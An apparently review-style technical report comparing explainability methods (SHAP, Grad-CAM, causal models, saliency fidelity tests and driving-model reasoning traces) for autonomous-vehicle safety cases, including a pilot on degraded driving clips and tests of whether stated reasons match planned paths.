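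To meet the other criteria for hazard identification, a method should give the size of each effect (H2), control for confounding (H3) and list triggering conditions (H4). Confounding occurs when a common cause makes one thing appear to cause another, as when dawn brings both fog and poor light. The data management criteria cover gaps in the data, its completeness and representativeness, and the link from each triggering condition to a data requirement. In operation, a method should provide a signal fast enough to use, detect anomalies and keep a safety indicator up to date. After an incident, it should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known and help engineers update the safety case.

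Some of these criteria follow the text of the standards closely, but Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that five are interpretations. For H2, they read a clause on evaluating risks and effects as requiring a number. H3 departs further from the text. ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks as one possible technique, and the team turned an advantage of that technique into a criterion for every method, so it is not surprising that causal methods do well on H3.

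### How the six methods score

The rubric covers six explanation methods: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations, the reasoning traces of driving models, structural causal models, and causal tracing, which tries to follow an error back to its origin.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
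| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues give two points for satisfying a criterion, one for partly satisfying it and none for failing. Let C be the set of criteria at a stage, σ(m) the points that method m earns there, K the two causal methods and N the four others. The gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K} \sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N} \sigma(m)}{2|C|}$$

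The gap is the best causal method's score minus the best non-causal method's score, divided by the highest possible score. Hazard identification has four criteria, so a method can score at most 8 points. The structural causal model scores 8, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues treat causal methods as required wherever the gap is at least 30%.

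| Stage | Criteria | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% | Causal method required |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0 | Other methods suffice |
| Data management | 3 | 50% | Causal method required |
| Model development | 1 | Negative | Reasoning traces score best |
| Verification | 2 | 0 | Other methods suffice |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | 0 | Reasoning traces tie with the causal model |
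| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% | Causal method required |

SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM only for verification. In runtime monitoring, the structural causal model and the reasoning trace each score 4 out of 6, so neither covers the stage alone. Model development has only one criterion, so one judgement decides the result.

The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold above zero and up to 50% picks out the same three stages. Priyadershi and colleagues also checked what happens if they misjudged one score by one step, for example by scoring a method as satisfying a criterion when it only partly does. In the worst case, the gap falls to 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management, so all three remain above the threshold.

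Two such errors would reduce the gap to 25% for incident investigation and about 17% for data management, both below the threshold. Hazard identification would stay above it, at 37.5%. The check guards against a single error, but a team that reads the standards too favourably to causal methods would probably make the same error in several cells.

### What researchers use

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 papers found by searching three databases in September 2023. The search took place before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, and the papers barely cover generative models, so the review is now most useful as a record of which methods researchers chose when they had no standard to guide them.

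Priyadershi and colleagues cite the review for the claim that SHAP is the most frequently used method, but the works the review describes do not support this. Only about three of them use SHAP or a variant, while about seven use Grad-CAM. Even more use attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks. The error does not affect the rubric's scores. If anything, correcting it makes the mismatch between practice and the standards look worse, because Grad-CAM fails 14 of the 19 criteria and SHAP fails only nine.

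They also report that structural causal models and causal tracing are absent from the literature. Among the papers reviewed, this is true of methods under those names, but some papers use similar methods. Several use Bayesian networks to plan a car's motion or predict what a pedestrian will do. Another introduces CEMA, a method that simulates alternative versions of a traffic scene to find what caused the car's plan. Its developers tested the explanations on more than 200 people online, which shows whether the public finds them helpful but not whether they would satisfy an assessor.

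One study in the review resembles hazard identification. Researchers trained a random forest, a large group of decision trees, to predict how well a camera-based detector would perform from information about the surroundings, then calculated Shapley values to estimate how much each condition mattered. An engineer could use these estimates to look for triggering conditions. However, Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that importance scores should not be confused with actual causes, and that Shapley values, heat maps and attention weights are neither consistent nor necessarily correct.

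### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on an NVIDIA driving model that outputs a planned path and a short written reason. They wanted to see how far each kind of degraded input moved the planned path, and whether the explanation methods could identify the cause. They took 1,996 clips of real driving and degraded them with extra brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors, each at several severities. Every clip appears once clean and 39 times degraded, which makes 79,840 rows of data.

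The pilot's formal purpose was to check that each method produces the type of output the rubric predicts, and each did. This was largely expected, since SHAP returns a list and a causal model returns a graph. It is more interesting to ask whether the list and the graph were correct.

The team used standard algorithms to infer the causal graph from the data. One of these, PC, starts with a connection between every pair of variables and removes those for which a statistical test finds no dependence. The significance level α sets how strong the evidence must be for a connection to stay. At the strict level of 0.01, only brightness, darkness and noise had a path to the change in the car's route. At 0.05, fog also had one, making four of the seven factors. Motion blur, rain and blocked sensors had no path even at 0.10.

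Other measures in the pilot show that those three do affect the route. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the omission to small effects and sparse data (at least 92% of the entries in the relevant columns are zeros). A better statistical test might detect the effects. But an engineer who relied on this graph for hazard identification would have left rain off the list of triggering conditions, even though the method satisfies every criterion for that stage.

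A much simpler comparison found all seven effects. The team measured how far the planned path on each degraded clip differed from the path on the clean one and averaged the results. They treat this comparison as correlational, but they also call it an average treatment effect, the usual name for the measured result of an intervention. The second label fits better because the engineers added the rain themselves and left the rest of the clip unchanged, which is the kind of intervention Pearl's second level requires. The pilot's best causal evidence therefore came from a controlled test that used no explanation method.

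SHAP explained the predictions of a separate model, which was trained to predict the change in route from features such as the severity of each degradation, the shape of the path and the type of scene. This model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in route change on new clips, so it was a poor approximation of the driving model's behaviour. Errors in the explanations may come from the approximation as much as from SHAP.

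The team looked in particular at silent failures, in which the planned path's endpoint moved by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the actual degradation among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases.

In one silent failure, the cause was extra brightness. SHAP ranked its severity eighth, behind seven features that described the shape of the path and the scene, so an engineer who read only the top of the list would have investigated the wrong features. The causal model did little better, because it flagged a symptom of the brightness change. The written reason contained no warning, by the definition of a silent failure.

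Engineers investigating an accident have no direct measurement of a degradation such as glare, so they must infer it from what the car recorded. When Priyadershi and colleagues tried to identify the degradation from such signals, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common one. They call this the central open challenge. It also makes their verdict on incident investigation less useful in practice, because the rubric requires a causal method there and the pilot's causal method could not tell a root cause from a symptom.

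**Reasoning traces.** Changes in the written reasons were a partial warning of large changes in route. Among the quarter of degraded clips whose routes changed most, the reason changed in 48.4%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) had already proposed using such changes to monitor a car in operation in *Lost in Fog*.

### Whether SHAP can show causes

SHAP's low scores rest partly on the claim that it answers only association questions, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. If that is true, SHAP cannot measure how much fog raises the miss rate, which is an intervention question. The Shapley formula uses v(S), the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. There is more than one way to fill in the missing inputs, and whether the claim is true depends on which one is used.

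*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example that adapts easily to driving. Suppose a model predicts a missed pedestrian (an output of 1) whenever the image contrast is low, and ignores its other input, fog. In the data, half the scenes have both fog and low contrast, and the other half have neither, so the average output is 0.5. In a foggy scene the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

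Conditional Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee's theory requires, fill in the missing input with values that fit the known one. Fog implies low contrast, so v(fog) = 1. Since v(contrast) = 1 as well, each input scores 0.25, and fog gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

Interventional Shapley values fill in the missing input from the whole data set, whatever the value of the known input. If only fog is known, the contrast is as likely to be high as low, so v(fog) = 0.5, the same as with no inputs. Fog now scores 0 and contrast 0.5, which correctly describes the model.

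Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional values are the right choice, and that they answer an intervention question in Pearl's sense. Pearl writes do(X = x) for forcing a variable to take a value, whatever would normally determine it. For a model f with output Y,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The left side is the average output when someone forces the inputs in S to their values. The right side is the average output when the inputs outside S vary as they do in the whole data set. In experiments on linear models, where the correct attributions are easy to calculate, the interventional values were closer to them than the conditional values were. The common SHAP software already computed interventional values, because Lundberg and Lee had adopted them as an approximation that was easier to calculate.

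SHAP is therefore not always associational. But the intervention is on the model's inputs, and Y is the model's output. Janzing and colleagues state that they are not describing causes in the world outside the computer. In the example, fog scores 0 even though it caused the low contrast, so an engineer looking for triggering conditions would rule it out. The limit is even clearer for a camera network, because its inputs are pixels and fog is not one of them.

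The brightness example may have a similar problem. If the path-shape features were recorded after brightness had changed the path, an explanation would attribute the effect of brightness to those features, just as it would attribute the effect of fog to contrast.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes another weakness of interventional values. To calculate them, the software must run the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a foggy scene with high contrast. The model had no such scenes in training, so its output on them may mean little. Conditional values avoid this, but only if someone first models how the inputs depend on each other.

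The calculation needs a causal graph to describe the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called do-SHAP, which takes Y to be the real outcome and lets each forced change spread along the arrows of the graph. Forcing fog to be present lowers the contrast, so v(fog) = 1 and fog scores 0.25.

This looks like the conditional result, but only because fog lowers the contrast. Suppose the data recorded whether oncoming cars had their fog lamps on instead of recording the fog. The numbers would be identical, but in this example switching on a lamp does not lower the contrast. The table gives the score of the fog or the lamps under each version, and contrast gets the rest of the 0.5.

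| Version | Fog | Fog lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional, on the model | 0 | 0 |
| do-SHAP, with a causal graph | 0.25 | 0 |

Only do-SHAP distinguishes a triggering condition from one that merely coincides with it, but only because someone specified in the graph that fog affects contrast and lamps do not. It therefore shares the main weakness of structural causal models. Even a correct graph may not be enough, because an unrecorded common cause can make an effect impossible to calculate from the data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to check by proving that if the effect of forcing each variable separately can be calculated, so can the effect of forcing every combination.

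Some causal versions of Shapley values can also mislead even when the causal graph is known. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced a version that lets changes spread through the graph but scores their effect on the model's output. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which this version wrongly assigns negative relevance to one of two inputs, despite using the true causal model.

None of these versions helps ordinary SHAP meet criterion H1, because they all still return a list of scores. Parafita and colleagues mention a related method, Shapley flow, that scores the arrows of a causal graph instead of its variables, and its output does contain directed paths. Priyadershi and colleagues maintain that no improvement to SHAP can turn a list into a chain. That is true when SHAP works without a causal graph, but with one, the rubric's distinction between causal and non-causal methods becomes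 less clear.

A developer who includes SHAP results in a safety case should at least state which version of SHAP produced them, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends for research papers. Otherwise an assessor cannot know whether a score of zero for fog means that fog is harmless or only that the model does not use it directly.

### How far to trust the verdicts

Priyadershi and colleagues call a causal method "required" when it clearly outscores the four non-causal methods in the rubric. Other evidence might work just as well. Fault trees could satisfy H1 and controlled tests on altered images could satisfy H2, but the rubric leaves them out because they aren't explanation methods. The rubric also compares methods one at a time, although a safety case can combine several.

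The verdicts also depend on reading "cause" in Pearl's sense and on the criteria the team derived from that reading. Without the two interpretive criteria for hazard identification, H2 and H3, the structural causal model would score 4 out of 4, and the published totals imply that no non-causal method could score more than 3. The gap could then be as small as 25%, which is below the threshold. The data management verdict is more robust to this change. Without its two interpretive criteria, the causal model would still lead by at least 50% on the remaining one, though a verdict based on a single criterion is fragile in other ways.

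The authors assigned all the scores themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods without seeing the original results, and a separate panel judge the interpretive criteria. They have committed to downgrading any verdict that the raters contest. Until then, the rubric is most useful as a list of questions to ask about a method, and its percentages deserve less weight.

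All four authors work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the driving model and the clips. This is a conflict of interest, but the results do not obviously favor the company. Reasoning traces, which NVIDIA's model produces, satisfy only three of the 19 criteria, and the authors openly report the pilot's failures.

The verdicts still allow some use of correlational methods. Priyadershi and colleagues find correlational or language-based methods comparable or sufficient at four of the seven stages. Even in hazard identification, where the rubric calls for a causal method, engineers could still use a correlational method such as SHAP to screen many conditions quickly and shortlist those that deserve closer study. Some wrong entries on the shortlist would do little harm. If engineers can reproduce a condition, such as rain or glare, they can then alter the images and measure its effect directly.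 A causal model can add more when they cannot repeat the event, as after an accident, but the pilot did no better than guessing on that task.

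## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

Priyadershi and colleagues' rubric allows Grad-CAM for verification, so a developer might give an assessor a few hundred heat maps as evidence that a detector responds to people and not to zebra crossings. The assessor would then have to check the maps' fidelity, which is whether they highlight what caused the detector's output. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) distinguishes fidelity from the model's accuracy. If a detector mistakes a signpost for a person, a faithful map highlights the parts of the signpost that caused the mistake.

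Engineers cannot check a saliency map against a correct one, because they do not know which pixels the network used. Researchers instead use indirect tests, all of which have weaknesses.

### Plausible and faithful maps

The easiest test is whether the map highlights the object. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box people drew around the object. A stricter version measures how much of the map's total weight falls inside the box.

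Both versions measure plausibility, or how well a map matches what a person would expect. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) defines plausibility as similarity to maps of human attention and measures fidelity separately. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (*RISE*, 2018) give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlights the road scores lower because the road is outside the car's bounding box.

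In a safety case, checking whether a saliency map's highlights fall inside the box around a pedestrian could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on the zebra crossing. A faithful map highlights the crossing and fails the test, while a map that only traces human outlines passes and hides the fault. Location is still useful once other tests have shown that a method is faithful, because highlights outside the box may then indicate a problem with the network.

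The word "fidelity" can also mislead. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of a wildlife detector, uses "localization fidelity" for how well the map focuses on the animal. It measures faithfulness separately, by removing the highlighted features and counting how often the detector then misses the animal. An assessor who reads "fidelity" in a report should check whether the developer measured localization or faithfulness.

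### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that leave human expectations out. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image and rank the regions by their scores.
2. Remove the top region, for example by painting it grey, and run the network again.
3. Remove the next region, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the network's output against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

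If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly and the area should be small. In an invented example, a detection starts with a score of 0.9 in an image with four regions.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the map | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

Each removal covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area for the map is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) ≈ 0.29, where each number in brackets is the average of two neighbouring scores. This area needs to be compared with the area for the random order, because some detection scores drop sharply whichever region is removed first, and any map would then get a small area. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses a similar control that removes the same number of items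 at random.

The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and adds regions in the map's order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Object detectors need a different output measure. If two people are in view and the test removes one, the network still reports a person. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which introduced a saliency method called D-RISE, therefore tracks one particular detection. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, formally define a deletion test on this basis. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, uses the score

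$$f(x) = \max_{(b,s)} \; \mathrm{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s$$

where b₀ is the box of the original detection, and b and s are the box and confidence of each person the detector finds in the altered image x. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection with confidence 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 scores 0.72, while a confident detection of somebody elsewhere in the image scores 0.

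### How removal distorts the result

Covering part of a street scene with a grey rectangle makes it unlike any image the network was trained on. The network's output may then fall because the image is strange, even if the covered region was unimportant. The output may also rise. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of the farmland in an aerial image, and the network's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval region on a blank background as a balloon.

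One repair, ROAR, retrains the model on images with the regions removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several saliency methods came close to random rankings under this test. But ROAR tests the retrained network, not the one in the car. The shape of a gap can also reveal what was removed, as when a person-shaped hole shows that a person was there. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that such leaks strongly influenced many earlier evaluations. Its own test, ROAD, skips the retraining and fills the gaps with estimated values.

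Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 saliency methods on more than 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They prove that this happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Blacking out a pixel subtracts its weight times its brightness from the model's output, so methods that rank pixels by that product get the best possible score. If the tester adds random noise instead, the change in output depends on the pixel's weight but not its original brightness, so methods that rank pixels by weight alone score best.

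Insertion gives steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score comes from images far from the training data, so the steadiness may reflect how the network handles such images. Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, an image generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow. The output stays high, and a faithful map fails the test. Picard and colleagues propose a fill computed from the network itself so that its second-to-last layer gives values near zero. This fill offers a better compromise than the existing ones.

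According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the measures deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD often rank the same methods differently, and a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can score better than leading methods on existing measures. A developer who reports one measure with one fill for removed pixels may have picked the combination that favours its method. Choosing the measure and the fill before anyone computes a map would prevent this.

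### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a map depends on the network. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the first, and recomputed the map after each step. A map that stays the same throughout this process cannot be explaining what the network learned, because the random weights have erased it.

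Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and drops negative signals on the way, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting maps by Grad-CAM's. Both produced almost the same maps from a random network as from a trained one. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image for these networks.

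The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. They could look convincing because people expect a pedestrian detector to use a pedestrian's outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's outcome depends on the images, so the check is less decisive than it first appeared. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images combined several objects, only one of which determined the label.

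*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight check to three detectors and four saliency methods. The results depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods did well on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and somewhat worse on SSD, while the two based on Guided Backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN. The team scored the maps by eye on only 15 detections. The paper concludes in one place that every method passes and in another that Faster R-CNN fails, which suggests that the test defines a pass loosely.

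If a saliency method fails the test, that is good grounds for rejecting it on that detector, but a pass is weak evidence in its favor because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

### Stability and agreement between methods

To test stability, engineers change an image slightly, confirm that the detector's output has barely changed, and compare the new map with the old one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two studies in which changes too small to see altered the saliency maps. An assessor would reasonably distrust a map that shifts from a pedestrian to a hedge because of invisible noise. But stability does not show that a map reflects the model. An edge detector produces very stable maps that explain nothing about the network, and an unstable map may be accurate if the network's inner workings are themselves unstable.

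*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. Retraining a detector may therefore change its saliency maps even if its test results stay the same.

Agreement between two methods doesn't confirm that either reflects the model, because they may share a flaw. Guided Grad-CAM, for example, incorporates Guided Backpropagation. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two methods may measure different things, as the conditional and interventional Shapley values for fog do.

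### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Such tests are still needed even though Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method to satisfy certain conditions, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model would respond if a feature changed.

Their main theorem applies to any method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, the condition from Lundberg and Lee's proof, requires the scores and a base value to sum to the output. The base value here is the model's average output over a set of comparison data called the baseline. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients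 along a path from the baseline to the image.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously within a range around its current value, and that some of the baseline data lie outside that range. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

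Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a detector reacts to small changes in the brightness of a zebra crossing. Let sensitivity be the chance that a rule based on the scores catches a detector that reacts, and specificity the chance that it clears one that does not, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that flags 90% of the detectors that react is only guaranteed to clear at least 10% of those that do not. An assessor could match that guarantee by ignoring the scores and flagging 90% of all detectors at random.

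A model with one input shows why. Suppose its output is 0.6 for the image in question. By completeness, the input's score is 0.6 minus the average output over the baseline. If that average is also 0.6, the score is zero, and if it is 0.1, the score is 0.5. In either case, the output could be flat around this image or rise steeply. The score can't be used to distinguish the two because it depends on the model's outputs far from the image.

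This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. The images were small and the experiments changed single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about a patch the size of a pedestrian. The theorem does extend to groups of features. It does not cover Grad-CAM or D-RISE, whose scores need not add up to the output, but this does not show that those methods are any more reliable.

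The scores are still reliable if the model is linear, and the gradient still correctly shows the effect of sufficiently small changes. Engineers can also change the feature many times and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model reacts to ten particular pixels. The test would raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of real reactions. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so engineers could treat a whole zebra crossing as one feature, repaint it in many scenes and count the missed pedestrians.

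### Fidelity tests on road and satellite images

Florez-Zela tested saliency maps for a standard pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, on 600 people it had correctly found, half from each of two sets of driving footage, PIE and JAAD. Each test used a crop about three times as wide and high as the person, so that it would not delete only distant background. To make each map, D-RISE blacked out parts of the crop in 2,000 random patterns and gave more weight to pixels that were visible when the detector still found the person. EigenCAM, the comparison method, summarises the activity in one layer of the network.

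D-RISE had an average deletion area of 0.112 and EigenCAM 0.350, which suggests that D-RISE is far more faithful, but the test may well have favored D-RISE. The test deleted pixels by painting them black, which D-RISE also does to build its maps. Picard and colleagues proved that, in linear models, this fill is ideal for RISE, D-RISE's predecessor.

The area also depended strongly on the starting detection score, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 for D-RISE. In the earlier example, halving every score would halve the area to 0.14, although the map would be no better. Uncertain detections therefore seem to get more faithful maps than confident ones. Florez-Zela corrected for this by comparing detections with similar starting scores. In the three middle score bands, D-RISE was still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048. The paper concludes that developers should validate explanations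 separately for each operating domain. The audit could not include people the detector missed, the cases an assessor worries about most, because there was no detection to explain.

*EIVE* (2026) presents a method of the same name, which builds a saliency map from a detector's attention weights. The table shows its results for correct detections by one detector, Deformable-DETR, on street scenes from the Cityscapes data set.

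| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Brightest point in the box | Weight in the box | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.006 | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| D-RISE | 0.142 | 0.171 | 46% | 1% | 16 |
| EIVE | 0.156 | 0.235 | 99.8% | 86% | 0.4 |

D-RISE does slightly better than EIVE on deletion, but EIVE does far better on location and also does better on insertion. Part of the location gap probably comes from D-RISE giving every pixel some weight, whereas the deletion test uses only the order of the pixels. Even so, an assessor's preference between the two would depend on which test they used. Grad-CAM does worst on both fidelity tests, which is a problem for developers who choose it because it is fast and familiar.

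*Smaller is Better* (2025) used ROAD to test saliency maps for traffic sign classifiers. The maps were more faithful when the networks had been pruned (had some of their connections removed). A developer may therefore be able to improve the explanations by changing the network instead of the explanation method, but would then have to repeat its safety tests.

For satellite and aerial images, Klotz and colleagues compared ten quality measures and five explanation methods on three data sets. Their networks labelled whole scenes and did not locate objects. Measures of stability and randomisation checks gave more consistent results than fidelity measures, which were sensitive to the choice of fill. Location measures were unreliable for land types that cover most of an image, because almost any map will overlap them. Klotz and colleagues also cite a review of about 200 publications in the field,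 of which only 16 evaluated their explanations quantitatively.

Railway engineers use heat maps with algorithms that recognise trackside signals and classify wheel defects, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Published fidelity tests on rail detectors are hard to find, so a railway assessor would mostly have to extrapolate from tests on cars.

### Why there is no pass threshold

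None of these studies proposes a fidelity score that a saliency map must reach to count in a safety case, and Florez-Zela warns against reading differences in the score as safety margins. A fixed limit on the deletion area would not work. On Cityscapes, every method *EIVE* tested had an area below 0.22 with Deformable-DETR and above 0.83 with DETR, an older detector. A limit of 0.5 would therefore accept every method on Deformable-DETR, even Grad-CAM, and reject every method on DETR.

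A developer could instead specify in advance the margin by which the saliency map must beat a random order, the share of detections on which it must do so, and the fill to be used. This commitment could be checked, but nobody has shown how the margin relates to the number of pedestrians a car will miss, and the integrity level depends on that number.

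## Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving models explain their decisions in words instead of heat maps. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and produce a planned path and a reasoning trace, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead." NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) presents the traces of its Alpamayo model as a way to enable safety auditing, but they can serve that purpose only if the stated reasons influenced the path.

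### How a model produces a reasoning trace

The core of a VLA is a language model that can process images as well as text. It writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the scene and on the tokens before it. The path comes next. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the two steps as

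$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

where x is the scene (the images, the car's recent motion and any text instructions), c is the trace and a is the path. The second step receives both the trace and the scene, so the model can work out the path from the images and ignore what it has just written. Standard evaluations would not reveal this, because they compare the text with reference answers and the path with a recorded drive. A model can score well on both without any connection between them.

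Designs also differ in how the reasoning trace connects to the path. AutoVLA writes the path as further tokens in the same sequence as the trace. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 writes a single sentence, and a separate module then generates the path from the language model's output. In ORION, the path planner receives an internal summary instead of the written text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some designs generate the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. In these designs, the text may only explain the action after the fact.

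### Disturbing the cameras

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested whether Alpamayo R1's stated reasoning and path change together when the images get worse. They ran the model on 1,996 clips of real driving, once with clean images and once with each of eight types of degradation. They used the same random seed each time, so any difference in output came from the images. They counted the reasoning as changed if even one word differed.

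| Degradation | Texts changed | Paths changed by more than 5 m | Correlation across clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.64 |
| Noise, level 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.64 |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.56 |
| Dense fog (about 100 m) | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.50 |
| Noise, level 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.50 |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.48 |
| Noise, level 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.44 |
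| Noise, level 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.38 |

The path changed by 21.8 metres on average when the text changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not. The gaps between the paths were smaller than these figures, because each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points of a 6.4-second path. A constant gap of 1 metre therefore counts as 8 metres, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a constant gap of 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to a gap of half a metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat anything above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. But if the gap grew steadily along the path, a score of 5 metres would mean that the two paths ended about 1.1 metres apart, roughly a third of a lane.

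The paper's headline result is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the text and changes in the path. It comes from only eight pairs of numbers. Each pair consists of the share of texts that changed and the average change in the path under one degradation, both calculated over 1,996 clips. Heavier degradation changes more texts and more paths, so the two figures would rise together even if a change in a clip's text did not help predict the change in that clip's path.

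Across the 15,968 individual comparisons, the correlation is 0.53, so whether the text changed accounts for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in how far the path moved. The last column of the table shows that the two are also correlated within a single degradation, but less strongly as the images get worse.

For a single drive, treating a changed text as an alarm is more useful. When the text changed, the path had moved by more than 5 metres in 83% of cases, but the text changed in only 65% of the cases where the path moved that far. The published counts imply that when the text stayed exactly the same, the path had still moved by more than 5 metres about 23% of the time, so an unchanged text is poor reassurance.

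The experiment also doesn't measure safety directly. It compares the path the model plans from noisy images with the one it planned from clean images, and both could be safe. Under the heaviest noise, 71% of paths moved past the limit, but the average distance from the path in the recorded drive rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The car never acted on its new plan, so the test produced no collision data.

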